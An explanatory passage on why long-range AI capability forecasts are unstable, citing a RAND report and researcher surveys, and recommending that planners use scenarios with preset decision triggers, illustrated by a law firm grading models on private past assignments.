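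Many tests will not last long enough to check a five-year forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* adds that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests do not exist yet. Longer forecasts of AI in general have also been unstable. The RAND report cites a large, repeated survey of AI researchers in which the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer from one round to the next.

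Some decisions, such as how many specialist doctors to train, can't wait for better evidence because training takes many years. For these, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat forecasts as scenarios. Planners would prepare for several plausible futures with serious consequences, without trying to settle which is most likely, and decide in advance which observations would make them change their plans.

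A law firm could keep 250 of its past assignments private and have its partners grade the best available model on them every year. It might plan to reduce its trainee intake only if the share of usable answers passed 80% two years in a row and serious mistakes stayed below a preset limit. That plan would work at any of the four rates in the table, although at the fastest rate models would reach 80% in about two years, leaving the firm little time to prepare.
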